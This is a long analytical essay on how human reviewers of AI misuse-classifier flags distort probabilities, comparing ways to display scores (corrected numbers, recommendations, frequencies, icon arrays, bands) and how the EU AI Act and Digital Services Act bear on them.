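| Reviewer | Weight on the score, relative to what it deserves | Weight on own reading, relative to what it deserves |
|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 1 | 1 |
| Discounts an overconfident classifier correctly | 1 | 1 |
| Distorts the printed score | 0.69 | 1 |
| Distorts the final probability, after reading everything | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Trusts own reading too much | 1 | Above 1 |
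| Stricter than the policy at every threshold | 1 | 1, but with a higher $k$ |

The last row describes a reviewer who worries more about misses. If that worry lowers a 10% threshold to 4%, it also lowers a 90% threshold to about 77%, whereas distortion raises the 90% threshold to 96%. The company needs data on both thresholds to distinguish worry from distortion.

The costs therefore have to vary. A company could compare decisions across its own penalties, such as a 24-hour pause and a permanent ban, or have reviewers judge old cases again with different costs. It should describe the costs rather than give a written cut-off, because a cut-off would leave reviewers nothing to weigh. If reviewers respond less than proportionally to costs, the formula gives γ divided by the value exponent, and this ratio determines how far the threshold moves.

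The company would also need outcomes for the flags that reviewers dismissed. Bail researchers struggle to get such data because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have fled. A misuse team can get it more easily by having experienced staff blind-label a random sample of all flags. These staff can judge whether a conversation broke the rules, but not whether a banned user would have gone on to hurt someone.

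Asking reviewers for a first estimate might change how they decide, so the company should leave the question out for some flags. It would need about 350 flags in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the action rate from 30% to 40%, and more if the same few reviewers handle most of the flags. Estimating γ separately for new and experienced reviewers would take several times as many, but it would show whether the distortion fades with practice.

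Spam and ordinary harassment would be the easiest places to start, because flags are plentiful and a wrong decision is usually reversible. For threats of violence, hiding a useful score from a reviewer could be dangerous, so a company would do better to use closed cases. But reviewers who know a case is closed may not be as afraid of missing an attack, so a γ measured that way might not describe how they handle live threats.

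## Which ways of presenting the score could correct for it?

If a reviewer acts on 5% as though it were 11%, a company could display a number below 5% that the reviewer would treat as 5%. Nizri and colleagues tried this with their inverse-weighting correction, and people's ratings followed the corrected scores more closely. A company could also leave the score alone and change what appears around it, for example by recommending an action. The company has to know how much its reviewers distort probabilities to correct the number, but it only has to know how bad each kind of mistake is to recommend an action.

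### Changing the number

The middle column below gives the exact correction for the 1992 function with γ at 0.69.

| Calibrated score | Shown to a reviewer who compares the score with a threshold | Shown to a reviewer who weighs both possible mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.36% | 0.35% |
| 10% | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 57% | 50% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 96.0% |

The columns differ most in the middle of the scale. Someone who weighs both mistakes treats a 50% chance as 50%, so a company that displayed it as 57% would introduce an error.

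How people feel about large losses affects the correction more at low scores. With Tversky and Kahneman's value exponent of 0.88, a score of 10% should be displayed as 5.7%. A company that ignored this and displayed 4.0% would overcorrect, and the reviewer would not act until the true probability reached 12.6%.

The correction misleads anyone who takes numbers literally. A reviewer with a γ of 1 sees 0.36% when the true figure is more than five times as high. With a threshold of 10%, this reviewer acts only when the true probability is above 17%. Suppose 1,000 flags score 15%, and missing misuse does nine units of harm while acting on an innocent user does one. The screen shows 8.1%, so the literal reviewer dismisses all of them. This does 1,350 units of harm, while acting on all of them would do 850.

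At the top of the scale, the same reviewer becomes too harsh and treats a true 80% as about 92%. If the threshold for closing an account is 90%, a reviewer given 1,000 accounts scored at 80% closes them all, including 200 that belong to innocent users.

The correction can mislead even the reviewer it is designed for, once that reviewer has read the conversation, because it allows only for distortion of the score. The reviewer may instead distort the final probability, after combining all the evidence. Suppose a flag scores 5%, its content is six times as common in misuse as in innocent use, and the threshold for acting is 20%. The true probability is 24%, so the reviewer should act. With the uncorrected score, 24% feels like 29% and the reviewer acts. With the corrected score, the reviewer treats the chance as 15% and dismisses the flag.

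A company could estimate γ for each reviewer, but people answer questions about gambles inconsistently, so the estimates would be rough. Two reviewers would also see different probabilities for the same flag, which would make it hard for them to discuss a case.

### Could reviewers learn to undo it?

The correction may also wear off. If reviewers learn the outcomes of enough flags, they could notice that about one in ten of those shown as 4.2% are misuse. A reviewer who mentally changes the 4.2% back to 10%, and then distorts the 10%, will act as if it were 17%, just as they would have with no correction. If the company then showed an even lower number, reviewers could learn to adjust for that too.

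Experience might also weaken the distortion, in which case a correction that suited a new reviewer would mislead the same person a year later. The people in the rain and loan experiments made only 20 decisions each, so we can't tell from their results how long a correction would keep working.

The displayed number would mislead anyone else who relied on it. Of 1,000 flags shown as 97.4%, about 100 are for innocent users, but an auditor would expect 26 and might conclude that the classifier was badly overconfident. A reviewer might also copy the 97.4% into a referral to the police, who have no reason to distort it as the company assumed reviewers would. The company would therefore have to store both numbers and use the calibrated one in every appeal, audit and referral. A user who appealed could reasonably ask why the person who closed the account saw a higher figure than the one on file.

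### Is it acceptable to show a false probability?

There is a serious case for doing so, because reviewers use scores to make decisions, and other people suffer when those decisions are wrong. In the earlier queue of 10,000 flags, the average distortion sent 1,880 innocent users' flags to specialists and added 800 units of harm. The correction would remove all 800 units, and it would add no harm if the reviewer were literal, because no flag in that queue scores between 10% and 17%. If a false number on an internal screen prevented that many mistakes, most of the affected users would presumably want the company to display it.

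Prospect theory distinguishes beliefs from decision weights, so a reviewer may believe the probability is 5% and still act as if it were 11%. The true score gives that reviewer a correct belief, which the corrected score replaces with a false one in order to fix the action. It is therefore wrong to call the corrected score more honest on the grounds that it leaves the reviewer with the right impression. Reviewers also use their beliefs for other things, such as writing case notes, advising colleagues and deciding whether to trust the classifier.

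Researchers who have found benefits from inaccurate confidence figures are cautious about using them. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, concede that in their experiments "the AI can mislead the user" and say their methods aren't yet suitable for practical use. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, the cell experiment in which overcautious probabilities taught novices best, concludes that this "does not license covertly misreporting model uncertainty". It recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and disclosing any altered version and its purpose.

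A company could follow that advice by calling the altered number a priority index and showing "42 out of 1,000" without a percent sign. That would avoid lying, but prospect theory predicts how people respond to stated probabilities, so it would give the company no reason to expect a 42 on a different scale to have the right effect.

The case against showing a false number is stronger, mainly because a company doesn't need one. To choose it, the company would have to estimate γ, the value exponent and how reviewers combine evidence, and rely on none of them changing. If it knows how bad each of the two mistakes is, it can work out the right action from the true score without these estimates.

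### Advice fitted to human behaviour

Vodrahalli and colleagues took a more empirical approach than prospect theory. They collected several thousand responses from people who classified paintings, city photographs, sarcastic comments and census records, then saw advice and could revise their answers. The "AI" advice was actually the average answer of an earlier group of people and was about 80% accurate.

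People changed their answers about half the time. The researchers therefore trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would respond to the advice, and another to predict by how much. They then searched for the displayed confidence that would lead these simulated people to the best final answers. If $A$ is the log-odds of the original advice, the display used

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(\alpha|A|+\beta),$$

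where $q$ is the displayed probability. Raising α stretches the differences between weak and strong advice, and raising β gives all advice a minimum level of confidence. The best β was large, so even advice that had been close to undecided appeared fairly confident.

In a new experiment with 50 US participants per task, the overconfident version improved accuracy in nearly every task. Among British participants, who did only two of the tasks, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The benefit was larger in the tasks where the advice was more accurate.

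That last result suggests that anything that made people follow the advice more was likely to help, because the advice was usually better than the person's own judgment. The same method could do harm in a misuse queue, because it pushes every score away from 50% when the threshold for acting may be 10%. With α and β both at 1, for instance, a misuse score of 20% would appear as 8%, and a reviewer who took that number at face value would dismiss a flag that was above the threshold. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest choosing a different measure of error when mistakes are very serious, which could solve this problem. They didn't test experts, and they assumed that people's responses to the advice stay the same over time.

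### Scores that fit the reviewer's own judgement

Even a reviewer who doesn't distort probabilities may be unable to make the best decisions from a calibrated score. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that a rational person never becomes less willing to act when their own suspicion or the score rises. They prove that for some perfectly calibrated scores, every decision rule that fits this assumption is worse than the best possible rule.

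For example, suppose that before seeing the scores, a reviewer sorts 2,000 flags by whether the conversation looks innocent or suspicious, and that wrongly acting on a flag is as bad as wrongly dismissing one.

| | Looks innocent | Looks suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.2 | 700 flags, 20 misuse (3%) | 300 flags, 180 misuse (60%) |
| Score 0.4 | 200 flags, 40 misuse (20%) | 800 flags, 360 misuse (45%) |

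The scores are calibrated, since 200 of the 1,000 flags scored 0.2 (top row) and 400 of the 1,000 scored 0.4 (bottom row) are misuse. But the best policy is to act on suspicious flags scored 0.2 and dismiss suspicious flags scored 0.4. This could happen if the higher-scoring conversations contain alarming words that raise both the classifier's score and the reviewer's suspicion, while the lower-scoring ones contain coded language that only the reviewer recognises.

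The best policy leads to 540 mistakes, but no reviewer would think of it without seeing the table. Among policies that never treat a higher score as more reassuring, the best is to dismiss everything, which leads to 600 mistakes.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the scores separately for each level of the person's own confidence, a form of multicalibration. The reviewer in the example would first record "suspicious" or "innocent" and then see a score of 60%, 45%, 20% or 3%. The best policy would now be to act on any score above 50%. Unlike the inverse-weighting correction, this makes the displayed number more accurate. The reviewer also no longer has to combine a hunch with a score, which people do badly.

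However, alignment doesn't eliminate probability weighting, because the reviewer could still overweight the 3% or underweight the 60%. The company also needs enough labelled flags at every combination of score and suspicion, and it has to recalibrate if reviewers' standards change. A reviewer who learned that recording "suspicious" raises the score could record it to justify a decision they had already made.

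The evidence for better decisions is encouraging but limited. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked at data from the four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. People with advice did better than the advice alone only in the city task, where alignment was best, and only slightly. Since the tasks differed in many other ways, this is weak evidence that alignment was the cause.

In their later card game, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez controlled alignment by choosing which cards each player saw. The small gain described earlier, about two points, came from recalibrating the AI's scores to the players' confidence, which cut the worst misalignment from 20 percentage points to 12. The evidence of improvement was very strong when players' first guess was right and weak when it was wrong. The realigned scores may therefore have helped mainly because fewer players abandoned a correct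 guess.

Alignment could also make scores easier to learn from. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) compare how fast a learner can find the best policy with and without it. With four levels of suspicion and ten levels of score, a learner who can't assume alignment has to work out the right action for 40 combinations. With perfect alignment, the learner has to find only four cut-offs, one for each level of suspicion. In simulations with data from the card game and the four earlier tasks, algorithms that assumed alignment learned faster in every case except the census task, where alignment was poor.

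The learners in those simulations were computer programs that received the correct answer after every decision. Corvelo Benz and colleagues do not establish how much alignment would help when the decision-maker learns the outcome after only one of the two possible actions, as often happens in misuse review.

### Leaving the score true

A company that keeps the calibrated score can still change how it reaches the reviewer. For a flag scored 0.05, with a threshold of 10%, the screen might show any of the following:

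| Method | What the reviewer might see |
|---|---|
| Recommended action | "Dismiss, unless the conversation at least doubles the odds of misuse" |
| Expected costs | "Expected harm: 0.45 if you dismiss, 0.95 if you act" |
| Natural frequency | "5 in 100 flags like this are misuse" |
| Priority band | "Low" |
| Reading first | No score until the reviewer has recorded a judgement |
| Outcome record | "Of the last 300 flags with this score, 14 were misuse" |

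No known study has compared these displays in misuse reviewers, and most of the evidence comes from courts and medicine.

### Recommending an action

With a recommendation, the reviewer doesn't have to weigh the score, because software compares it with the cost-based threshold. The reviewer only has to decide whether the conversation contains enough new evidence to change the result, and the company can calculate how much is enough. To raise the probability of misuse from 5% to 10%, the odds have to rise from 1:19 to 1:9, so the reviewer needs evidence that is about 2.1 times as common in misuse as in innocent conversations.

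The best evidence that recommendations change decisions comes from Kentucky's 2011 bail policy. Judges there already had risk scores, and the policy added a recommendation not to require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared these defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the policy made no recommendation. Decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% for the low-risk and moderate-risk groups.

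The policy also required judges to consider the scores, so some of that rise could have come from judges paying attention to them for the first time. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the scores in about 80% of cases, and attributed a rise of 30% to 40% in borderline cases to the recommendations alone. As a further check, she looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could hardly have learned anything new from these people's scores, yet the share spared money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

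Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge risks for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the policy recommended release. Misuse reviewers may also fear blame for dismissing a flag that turns out to matter. A recommendation could therefore reduce overreaction to low scores even if the overreaction comes from fear of blame rather than probability weighting.

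People still overrule recommendations, often for the worse. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a research summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a setting where judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones. When judges could overrule the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have. That favours making reviewers explain overrides, but not forbidding them, because the other 10% of judges did no worse than the algorithm.

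The opposite danger is that reviewers defer to the recommendation. If they follow "dismiss" without reading the case, the company has in effect automated the decision while leaving a person to take the blame. The recommendation also applies the company's view of how harmful each kind of mistake is to every case. If the company underestimates the harm of a wrongful ban, every reviewer who follows the recommendations will ban too many people. Reviewers who distort the probabilities themselves at least make different mistakes from one another.

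Reviewers might defer less if they saw the expected loss from each action and drew their own conclusion. The figures could also help them rank flags that involve different amounts of harm.

However, the 1992 experiment is evidence against relying on expected costs. The students saw the expected value of every gamble on the screen, and their choices still produced the probability weighting curve. The figures might work better in a review queue, because reviewers are instructed to minimise harm, while the students were free to follow their own tastes for risk. But a company would have to tell its reviewers to choose the action with the lower expected cost, and it may as well recommend that action instead.

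Expected costs can also look more precise than they are. A reviewer who sees 0.45 and 0.95 may not realise that both depend on somebody's judgement that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so the company should show that ratio too.

### Would "2 in 100" work better than 2%?

Health researchers often recommend natural frequencies, such as "2 out of 100 people like you". According to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a 2026 article on explaining the risk of broken bones, people consistently find them easier to understand than percentages. Frequencies also make it clear what the probability refers to, so "2 in 100 flags like this are misuse" is harder to misread as a statement about how serious the misuse would be.

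Frequencies can be easier to understand but also more alarming, which is a discouraging result from the studies closest to misuse review. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) surveyed forensic psychologists and psychiatrists about the risk that patients would harm someone after leaving hospital. Clinicians who were given a patient's risk as a frequency saw the patient as much more dangerous than those who were given a comparable probability. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to the more frightening images that frequencies bring to mind, such as 20 violent patients when people read "20 out of 100 patients".

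*Communicating violence risk* (Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues, 2002), a follow-up with 226 clinical psychologists, found that frequencies and vivid descriptions of violence both led to more cautious decisions, but only among clinicians who worked in forensic facilities. These clinicians judge dangerous people for a living, so they are probably a better guide to reviewers of violent threats than the general public is. Showing such reviewers "2 in 100" instead of "2%" could make them overreact even more to low scores.

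By contrast, *Comparison of the Distortion of Probability Information in Decision Under Risk* mentions reports that people underweight small probabilities and overweight large ones when they see relative frequencies. A company therefore can't be confident about the direction or size of the effect.

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) reports a skin cancer experiment that appears to favour showing the score as a frequency. Fifty people without medical training judged whether moles in 15 photographs were cancerous, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. Those who disagreed with the AI were more likely to switch when its confidence was higher, but this effect was detectable only when the confidence was shown as a frequency, not as a raw or calibrated percentage.

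But the frequency display also added a second number. For a confidence of 72%, people read that the AI would predict 72 of 100 similar samples to be benign, and that 51 of those 72 would really be benign. Cao and colleagues got the 51 by multiplying 72 by 72%. The same method would turn a confidence of 90% into 81 and a confidence of 60% into 36. This widens the gap between the two from 30 to 45, so people may have responded to the wider spacing, as they may have in the rain and loan experiments.

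Showing frequencies didn't stop people from following bad advice. When the AI was wrong and disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 57% of the time with frequencies, 61% with calibrated percentages and 44% with no confidence figure. Only about a dozen people saw each display, and these differences were well within what chance could produce.

Pictures may be a better way to show that most low-scoring flags are innocent. An icon array for a 2% score would contain 100 figures, two of them coloured. *Icon arrays reduce concern over COVID-19 vaccine side effects* reports a randomised experiment in which people read about rare side effects of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. On a scale from 0 to 1, their aversion to the vaccine rose by an average of 0.53 if they saw an icon array and 0.66 if they didn't. Giving the risk as a percentage rather than a ratio made no clear difference to most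 answers.

In *Too Worried to Judge*, a study of medical decisions, people found icons easier to understand than written frequencies, and icons made them better at noticing when two probabilities differed. Someone with a flattened weighting curve needs help noticing such differences. Tiede, Henninger and Kieslich (2021), in *Revisiting the Open Sampling format*, describe a related display for gambles, a 10-by-10 grid of randomly arranged outcomes, and note that earlier research found it led to better and faster choices.

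An icon array takes up space and can't easily show a score of 0.1%. It may also have little effect on a reviewer who sees hundreds a day. For violent threats, it still seems safer to try than "2 in 100" alone, because the reviewer can see the 98 false flags as well as the two correct ones.

### Bands and lost information

Priority bands replace the number with a label, so reviewers have no stated probability to distort. If "low" means below the threshold for acting and "high" means above it, each band amounts to a recommendation about whether to act.

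A reviewer who sees only a label can't accurately combine the score with what they find in the conversation. Suppose that every score below 10% is labeled "low", and the reviewer finds something twice as common in misuse as in innocent use. That evidence raises a 1% probability of misuse to about 2%, and a 9% probability to about 17%. The reviewer should dismiss the first flag and act on the second, but can't tell them apart because both are labeled "low".

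Bands also exaggerate small differences at their edges. The Kentucky judges saw risk levels, and their bail decisions jumped at the line between low and moderate risk, which let Albright estimate how many judges used the levels. Yet defendants just on either side of that line were almost equally risky. A company that uses bands to sort a queue should therefore let reviewers see the exact score when they open a flag.

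### When should the reviewer see the score?

A review tool could hide the score until the reviewer has read the conversation and recorded a judgement. The score then can't discourage careful reading, and the company gets the reviewer's initial estimate, which it needs to measure distortion or align its scores. Cao and colleagues cite earlier research in which delaying an AI's suggestion significantly reduced people's reliance on its mistakes.

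Delaying the score doesn't correct how much weight the reviewer gives it once it appears. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), which studied how self-confidence affects people's use of AI advice, found that people could still decide wrongly when their own confidence and the AI's were both well calibrated. The paper suggests that people's perception of the AI's confidence may need calibrating too.

People may also treat agreement as confirmation. In the skin cancer experiment, when participants' first answer matched the AI's, they changed it in only six of 375 cases. If the same threatening sentence led to both the classifier's flag and the reviewer's suspicion, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

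*Are You Really Sure?* acknowledges that asking for an independent judgement first may not suit work where speed matters. An extra 30 seconds on each of 10,000 flags adds up to about 83 hours. Reading first also exposes reviewers to disturbing material they might otherwise have skipped. A company could require the independent judgement only for serious or borderline cases.

The scale on which reviewers record their estimates also matters. In the survey by Slovic and colleagues, clinicians gave lower estimates of a patient's risk when the answer scale had more options among the small probabilities. A reviewer who can choose only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on cannot record 2%, and may round it up to 10% to avoid ruling out misuse. If most flags score below 10%, the scale needs finer steps in that range.

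Reviewers who see a record of how earlier flags turned out get some of the experience that can weaken overweighting, without having to wait for it. Unlike their memory, the record can include the outcomes of dismissed flags, if experienced staff check a random sample of them. It also helps reviewers judge whether they can trust the classifier. But small counts vary by chance. If 300 flags each month have a calibrated score of 5%, the number that are real misuse could easily be 9 one month and 20 the next, and reviewers might become stricter or more lenient in response to chance alone. A company could reduce this problem by showing a longer record and updating it less often.

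Showing a recommended action beside the true score has the strongest case of these methods. It directly addresses the comparison that probability weighting distorts, and there is field evidence that professionals respond to it. The company should also show how much new evidence would justify overruling the recommendation, because otherwise the reviewer can do little but agree.

### What European law requires

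Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, particularly when the system gives recommendations. The article doesn't prescribe a format for the output, such as percentages or frequencies.

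A secret inverse-weighting correction would be hard to reconcile with this article, because someone who doesn't know about the change can't correctly interpret a score of 0.36% as 2%. Recommendations are compatible with the article if reviewers have the time and authority to reject them.

But most misuse classifiers probably fall outside the article. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as employment, credit, border control and policing, but not ordinary content moderation. A system that assesses for the police whether someone is likely to commit a crime can be high-risk. A system that a company uses to score its own users' conversations isn't obviously high-risk, even if the company occasionally refers one to the police on its own initiative.

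A tool that assesses the reviewers could be more likely to count as high-risk than the classifier they use. The high-risk employment category includes AI systems that evaluate workers' performance or allocate tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. If a company estimated each reviewer's γ and used AI to decide who should get which flags, that system might fall into this category.

The Digital Services Act applies more directly to moderation, though it regulates what companies tell users and the public, not what reviewers see. When a hosting service removes content or suspends an account for breaking its rules, it generally has to give the user a statement of reasons, including whether it used automation to detect the content or make the decision. Larger services must also publish indicators of the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. Online platforms, apart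 from small ones, must let users complain and can't decide those complaints by automation alone. These duties apply less clearly to private conversations with a chatbot than to a social network.

None of this requires a company to give the user a misuse score. But if the company cites one in a statement of reasons or an appeal, it needs to cite the calibrated score, and if it showed its reviewer something else, it would have to explain the difference.

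The Act also requires hosting services to notify the authorities when they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, but it doesn't define "suspicion" as a probability. A company that wants its reviewers to apply the same standard to a 5% flag and a 50% flag will have to choose that probability itself and tell them what it is.
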